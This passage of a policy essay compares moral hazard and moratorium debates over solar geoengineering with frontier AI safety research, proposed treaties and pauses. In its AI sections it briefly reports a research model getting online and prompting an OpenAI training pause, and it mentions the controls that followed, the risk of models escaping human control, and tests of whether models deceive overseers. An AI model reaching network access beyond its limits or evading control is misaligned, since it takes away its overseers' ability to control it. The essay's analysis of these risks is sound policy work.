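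The largest study, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed advertisements for an American environmental group to about 340,000 Facebook users. Most versions made little difference. But in one trial, 2.06% of liberals who saw a message about cutting emissions signed up for the group's newsletter, compared with 0.89% of those who saw a message that described solar geoengineering and warned them not to be distracted by it. In a separate trial of the same messages, "likes" for the group's page did not fall. The geoengineering messages were longer, so some readers may have lost interest in the advertisement rather than in the climate. Merk and Wagner doubt that such experiments are a good guide to what would happen in real policy debates.

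### A game about collective action

Surveys and donations test people one at a time, but cutting emissions depends on what others do. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) studied this with a game for groups of four. In the simplest version, each player starts with 50 tokens and could lose them all. Every token paid into a shared account protects 1% of what each player has left. If everyone pays 25, the group is fully protected and each player keeps 25. Purely selfish players would pay only 10 each, which protects 40% of their remaining 40 tokens and leaves them with 16.

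Some groups also had a risky remedy that any player could use for free if the shared account fell short. It would either save everyone's tokens or destroy them all. At a 90% chance of success, the remedy is worth 45 tokens to a player who has paid nothing, so selfish players should pay nothing. At 30%, it is worth only 15, less than the 16 they could keep without it, so they should still pay 10.

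Real players paid more when the remedy was available, but the researchers found no significant increase when it had a 90% chance of success. The threat that somebody might use a dangerous remedy seems to have encouraged cooperation. If so, this effect could fade as research makes geoengineering look safer.

### Governments and companies

None of these studies shows how a finance ministry or an oil company would behave. Olaf Corry makes this objection in an online discussion of the study by Antoan and colleagues, pointing out that most Americans already want faster action on emissions and haven't got it. He expects elites to have more say than the public over geoengineering. Duncan McLaren, who replied alongside Aldy, adds that politicians and businesses have stronger incentives than individuals to look for excuses to delay. A company could use geoengineering to lobby for new oil fields even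 if the public ignored the idea.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that Andrews and colleagues ran a game in which some players acted as policymakers and others as citizens. The citizens showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers partly expected them to. Real leaders might misjudge the public in the same way, though players in a game don't face the lobbying or elections that shape real policy.

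### Research as a defence

In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker argue that research protects against moral hazard by exposing remedies that do not work. Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation, adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the bottom. When scientists proposed it in 1988, it seemed to offer a complete answer to global warming. More than a dozen field experiments then cast doubt on how much carbon it would store and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other methods. Bodansky and Parker argue that without those experiments, governments might have tried iron fertilisation on a large scale in a crisis.

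They also cite Britain, where the government received detailed advice on geoengineering in 2009 and funded three research projects. The projects ended in 2014 and nobody renewed them. British emissions fell by more than 30% after 2009, and in 2019 the country set a legally binding net-zero target.

Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that the same problem would make any effect on emissions hard to establish, even in retrospect. Britain is also an easy case because it never had a remedy close to ready. In the model, *g* was near zero, so the government had little reason to relax its efforts.

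The iron experiments are better evidence, but they only show what happens when research results are discouraging. Encouraging results would increase *g* and give governments a reason to cut emissions less. Bodansky and Parker accept that research might find stratospheric aerosol injection feasible and safe. McLaren doubts that small experiments could establish this, since such experiments can test how particles react but not how the whole climate would respond. He favours research under binding international rules, agreed in advance and designed to keep the research from weakening emission cuts.

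### Clark's challenge to the usual defence

Defenders of geoengineering research usually insist that it is no reason to slow emission cuts, but Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, argues that their own reasoning implies that it is. A common defence is that governments should reduce costs where they can, and safe geoengineering would reduce the cost of warming that is already unavoidable. But a slower move away from fossil fuels would also save money if something else prevented the extra warming. Anyone who supports geoengineering because it saves money therefore has a reason to support slower cuts as well. Clark applies the same argument to the claim that geoengineering would help the poor, who also benefit from carbon-intensive goods such as steel and concrete.

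Economic models used in climate policy lead to the same conclusion. Drawing on a 2018 study by Heutel and colleagues, Clark calculates that including geoengineering allows humanity to emit roughly 600 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide before the amount in the atmosphere peaks. That is about 15 years of emissions at today's rate.

Clark thinks people can agree to oppose "delay" only because they mean different things by it. Some economists mean cutting emissions less than would be best once geoengineering is available, while many other people mean cutting them less than governments should have without geoengineering. When the government in the model reduces its cuts from 1.5 to 1.0, it delays only in the second sense.

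Her own objection to slower cuts is that later generations would have to keep spraying until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide, to avoid termination shock. Clark cites an estimate that removing 30 billion tonnes a year from the air with machines would use more than half as much energy as the world uses now. At that pace, removing the extra 600 billion tonnes would take 20 years.

In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, Clark identifies an inconsistency in one argument for geoengineering. Some supporters want it because they think self-interested governments will not cut emissions fast enough. They should then expect the same governments to cut even more slowly once geoengineering is available. That possibility is a stronger reason for concern than anything in the surveys, because it does not depend on a change in public opinion. Clark does not, however, call for an end to research.

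### Does AI safety research make dangerous AI easier to justify?

In AI, companies and governments decide how fast to develop the technology, so experiments on the public are of little help. Critics worry mainly that safety research gives companies an excuse. One online post is titled *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. A commenter on the post asks whether 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, lends AI companies credibility by recommending jobs there.

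One respondent in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* accepts that safety researchers should usually avoid purely ceremonial roles, but disputes that safety research at big companies is obviously ceremonial and sees value in some researchers knowing what goes on inside those companies.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that the companies' safety efforts are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is a real reason to stay. He supports safety research itself and founded LawZero, a non-profit that does it. His letter is partly an appeal for recruits.

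In the letter, Bengio also admits to thinking that resembles moral hazard. He writes that he used to tell himself others would find fixes for any catastrophic risks in time, which let him continue with work he loved. This is one man's memory, but he was building the technology rather than answering a survey about it.

None of these writers measures whether safety research has made any company build more dangerous systems. That would require knowing what the company would have done without that research, and the same comparison is missing for Britain's emissions. Watching what happens when safety staff leave a company would not settle the question either, because the company might slow down or might continue at the same speed with fewer precautions.

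The model gives some reason to keep working on the remedy. When the remedy works, relaxing efforts to remove the danger cancels only half of its benefit, so the remaining danger still falls from 1.5 to 1.0. But some AI safety research can add to the source of the danger by making the product more useful, whereas geoengineering's reflective particles do not produce carbon dioxide. Training an AI model on human feedback, for example, can make it less likely to give harmful answers and also better at following instructions, which helps to sell it and pay for the next one.

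Suppose safety research removes 1 unit of danger but adds 0.5 by speeding up development, raising the total from 3 to 3.5. A developer who counts only the benefit reduces its other precautions from 1.5 to 1. The remaining danger is 3.5 − 1 − 1 = 1.5, the same as without the safety research (3 − 1.5 = 1.5). Testing whether a model deceives its overseers does less to improve the product than research that also speeds up development, and a bad result can make the next model harder to justify, much as the iron experiments made ocean fertilisation harder to defend.

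## Would a moratorium or non-use agreement work for frontier AI?

Many opponents of solar geoengineering want governments to rule it out altogether, or at least to adopt a moratorium, which suspends an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. By some accounts, governments adopted a moratorium on geoengineering in 2010.

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

That year, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty that almost every country has joined but the United States has not, adopted a decision on geoengineering. It advises governments to hold off on geoengineering, apart from the small controlled studies described earlier, until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the risks.

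People disagree about the decision's force because its text, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, only "invites" governments "to consider" this guidance. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* therefore calls the decision non-binding and says people exaggerate it. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), calls it a moratorium, as does the campaign group ETC Group in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024).

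The treaty's secretariat asked governments in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to carry out the decision, and only five replied. In a later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the parties recalled having noted that existing international law was an "incomplete basis for global regulation". In 2024 they used stronger language and urged one another to ensure that the original decision was implemented. But the United States, one of the two countries that could probably deploy solar geoengineering against strong opposition, is still outside the treaty.

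A weak law can still restrain people who think it is stronger than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which nobody in England pursued for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The 2010 decision on geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity has had no such effect in Britain, which is a party to the convention and now funds outdoor experiments.

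### The 2022 proposal

In January 2022, 16 authors led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed a stronger measure. In *Solar geoengineering*, they argue that nobody could govern planetary deployment fairly under the present international system. Somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where and for how long to spray, and who should pay for any damage. Every country would be affected, and the poorest people would be the most exposed to side effects.

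Fairness would therefore require giving vulnerable countries real control, including a collective veto. Biermann and colleagues see little sign that states able to build the technology would agree. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot enforce its decisions. The Security Council has enforcement powers but cannot act against its five permanent members.

This is a demanding standard. Poor countries have no veto over other people's emissions either, so badly governed cooling might still leave them better off than badly governed warming. Biermann and colleagues reply that a policy cannot achieve climate justice by serving one part of it and violating another. Someone who cares more about reducing suffering than about consent has reason to disagree.

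Governments that joined their non-use agreement would make five commitments:

1. Stop national funding agencies from supporting development of the technology.
2. Ban outdoor experiments in areas under their control.
3. Refuse to grant patents for it.
4. Never deploy it, even if someone else develops it.
5. Oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions, including in the assessments of the UN's climate science panel.

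The agreement would start with a coalition of willing governments and bind only those that signed. Biermann and colleagues think the European Union, the African Union and a few other developing countries could command voting majorities in international bodies if they joined. They also expect the agreement's signal to discourage funders, companies and universities in countries that had not signed.

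### Objections and replies

Critics fear that the agreement would suppress useful research. Biermann and colleagues reply that it would leave atmospheric and climate science alone, and that bans on biological and chemical weapons have not stifled biology or chemistry. However, they do intend to discourage some research on solar geoengineering itself. They write that government pledges of non-use would reduce incentives for further research, and they want the subject to become unattractive to serious research groups.

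In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, a signatory defends the call for one but accepts that people can too easily read it as a wider ban on research, and reports that it has polarised the field. The signatory would prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban and says that well-governed research might change their mind.

Another objection, raised in Just Security, is that an agreement would bind only those already inclined to be careful, because governments that want to keep the option of deployment would demand weak terms or stay out. Biermann and colleagues rely on stigma to restrain the rest. Stigma works well on a university that needs grants and a good reputation, but less well on a government that sees a military advantage or a company that already has investors.

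A moratorium would also be hard to negotiate because its supporters want different things. Just Security distinguishes people who want to prevent deployment permanently, people who want a pause until better rules exist, and people who hope a ban on deployment will make research more acceptable. They would disagree about where research ends and deployment begins, and about what should end the moratorium. Biermann and colleagues leave open whether the non-use agreement they propose should be permanent.

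Pauses can also outlast their original purpose. Countries suspended commercial whaling in 1982 until they had assessed whale stocks, and Just Security says the pause has become a ban in practice. Opponents of geoengineering may welcome that precedent, but it gives anyone who wants to keep geoengineering available a reason not to sign a moratorium.

Instead of a moratorium, Just Security proposes a norm that deployment is premature. Any government, funder or research group could adopt it immediately, without a treaty, while continuing research. Governments could also require researchers to register projects in advance, publish their results and assess the environmental effects of larger outdoor experiments. Just Security concedes that this would not stop an irresponsible state, but argues that a moratorium would not either. The norm is easy to accept now because it does not specify when deployment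 would stop being premature, but for the same reason it would be of little help once someone claims that deployment is justified.

### How far restraint has held

Support for non-use of solar geoengineering has grown since 2022. According to the non-use campaign's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*, Africa's environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023 and again in 2025, and Mexico announced a ban on experiments. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), reports that the European Parliament called for a non-use agreement in December 2023. The campaign's *Precaution Means Non-Use* reports that more than 600 academics back the idea.

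Research has grown too. Britain's programme is worth £56.8 million, according to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026). Some of that money pays for studies of how governments might negotiate over deployment. In two of these studies, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to outweigh climate concerns, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. Those results support Biermann's doubts about fair governance, although they come from a programme that his agreement would forbid. In the United States, Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) lists 45 research activities meant to settle whether anyone could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly.

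In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavík for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is starting to operate more openly but is still divided over money, governance and deployment. Two of DSG's leaders attended both this meeting and a larger Arctic conference in the city, which included at least six sessions touching on the subject. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* reports that some participants pushed to move faster with fewer constraints, and that few people had come from the poorer countries most exposed to climate change.

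The private company Stardust has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Another, Make Sunsets, has only 13 months of cash left (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*).

A new legal argument for non-use appeared in November 2026. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises a paper by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues on the precautionary principle, which ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that nobody could safely obtain such evidence for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would show how it affects the climate. They therefore reject the view of the UN Environment Programme, which found in May that the technology is not a viable response to climate change but still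 thought it prudent to continue research under global oversight.

McLaren's doubts about small experiments support the same conclusion, although such experiments can still show that a particle is harmful. AI developers face a similar difficulty. They can test weaker models, but a model that could escape human control may behave differently, and building one to find out creates the risk that it escapes.

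By late 2026, the taboo on solar geoengineering research had largely gone, but nobody had deployed the technology at scale. It is unclear how much restraint contributed to the lack of deployment.

### Did restraint prevent deployment?

AI Impacts included geoengineering in a project on valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. Its 2023 case study argues that opposition first limited published papers and then outdoor experiments, and that large countries will not deploy a technology whose risks nobody has measured. It concludes that preventing research can prevent use, and that small groups of advocates can block individual projects.

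The conclusion about small groups rests on SPICE and SCoPEx, but campaigners' opposition may not fully explain why either project ended.

A serious rival explanation for why solar geoengineering has not been used is that no single actor stood to gain enough from it. AI Impacts' own figures support this. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. For an oil company, the gains look marginal and the backlash could be costly. A large country might see a net gain of about $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the global gain.

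A later post, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this uncertainty about who would benefit the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation. The post finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed geoengineering, since it would work within months to years and warming has not yet become very costly. But it adds that this does not explain why there has been so little research. Small experiments are cheap and scientists wanted to do them, so opposition is a better explanation for the lack of experiments than for the lack of deployment. The lack of suitable aircraft would also have prevented rapid deployment, even without opposition.

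### Where frontier AI differs

The rival explanation matters because nobody could say that AI developers have little to gain.

| | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Small so far, and dependent on governments as customers | Large, from products already on sale |
| Size of the field | One or two papers a year under the taboo | A huge literature and many established careers |
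| Public money | Important for research | Companies and investors pay for most frontier work |
| Detection | Sustained deployment would need a visible fleet | Training a model can look like other work in a data centre |
| Harm from one violation | Small if the spraying is brief | Possibly global |

Frontier AI has far more private funding than solar geoengineering. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which AI Impacts cited in 2023, is more than 130 times what Stardust has raised. Cutting off public grants would therefore do little to slow frontier AI. A taboo would also come late, because people have already built careers on the work they would have to give up.

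The last row of the table may matter most. If countries build only one in twenty of the nuclear power stations they might have built, they produce roughly a twentieth of the waste. The same reduction in AI systems that could escape control might not prevent a catastrophe, because one such system might be enough to cause it. If so, AI Impacts warns, even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

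Detection could be easier than the table suggests. AI Impacts notes that lessons from nuclear power would transfer better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that outsiders can track. Frontier training currently uses very large data centres full of specialised chips, though inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

Maas looks at a much wider range of cases. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust", and nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments show restraint because they forget the weapons that were never built.

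Maas's list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds, since he set out to collect cases of it. Many of the cases had little to do with caution. Some projects cost too much, and officials stopped others in bureaucratic disputes. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. He adds that AI mostly lacks the features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable products along the way, and a single institution in charge. He still recommends studying restraint as a backup.

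### Two proposals for an AI treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. Later proposals have relied on governments to enforce a limit.

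*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) proposes banning the development of any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computing power. Like the non-use agreement's ban on outdoor experiments, the ban would stop a particular activity above a certain scale and leave smaller work alone.

A fixed cap on the computing power used for training weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years the cap allows a model that would once have needed eight times the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) addresses this by proposing both a limit on the size of training runs and a ban on research that leads towards AI that far surpasses humans. The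 proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is meant to halt progress towards such AI while letting people keep using existing AI.

Their ban on research goes further than anything in Biermann's proposal and would turn a research taboo into law. It would also be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect a researcher testing an idea on a small machine.

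Biermann's other commitments are poorly suited to frontier AI. Refusing patents would not deter companies that can keep their methods secret. Opposing AI in international institutions would work against both treaties, which need an institution to check compliance.

The choice of first members matters even more. Biermann's coalition could begin with countries that have no plans to deploy geoengineering, because its main purpose is to make the technology disreputable. A group of countries without frontier developers would have little direct control over frontier AI. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead, and they want checks on chips because neither country trusts the other. A smaller coalition would have real leverage only if it included countries that supply something developers need, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most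 advanced chips.

### What happens when companies hold back

Companies can pause without a treaty. After its research model got online, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

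This shows that a leading developer will stop when it has a specific fault to fix, but it is weak evidence about a longer pause. OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting, and the 11-day pause gave its competitors little time to get ahead. A pause until researchers know how to control much more capable AI could last for years, and a company that stopped alone could lose customers and staff to rivals that continued.

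An agreement among competitors to stop together carries a legal risk. On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's pause began, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

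The suit's claims are only allegations, and publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as making a secret deal. The suit may still make companies more cautious about discussing a joint pause. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Geoengineering researchers never had this problem, because they had no customers who could claim to have lost a better product. A law requiring every developer to pause would largely avoid it too, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

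### The overhang objection

Even a pause that everyone obeyed might end badly, with AI advancing in a sudden jump. During the pause, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods, which would leave developers with unused capacity for progress, known as an overhang.

A temporary ban on larger training runs could delay AI progress but leave people less time to test each new level of ability and adapt to it. Suppose the largest run normally uses four times as much computing power each year. Governments forbid larger runs for two years, while the computing power available to developers doubles annually. Without the ban, the largest run would have grown sixteenfold in that time. When the ban ends, developers can immediately begin a run four times as large as the last one, an increase that would normally have taken a year.

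The size of the jump depends on how the pause is designed. Limiting chip production would shrink it, as would the research restrictions Scher and colleagues propose. Governments could also raise the limit in steps. During the pause, safety researchers might learn enough to make the next models less dangerous, although they would have no stronger models to study.

An overhang resembles termination shock in that something held back returns quickly. But termination shock happens when people stop using a technology, so a ban on solar geoengineering prevents it. Lifting the ban would not suddenly cool the planet, because somebody would first have to design and build the aircraft. An AI overhang is released when a pause ends, and by then the chips might already be installed. The governments ending the pause could at least choose how quickly to let developers use them, while a country that lost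 its spraying fleet in a war could not control how fast the warming returned.
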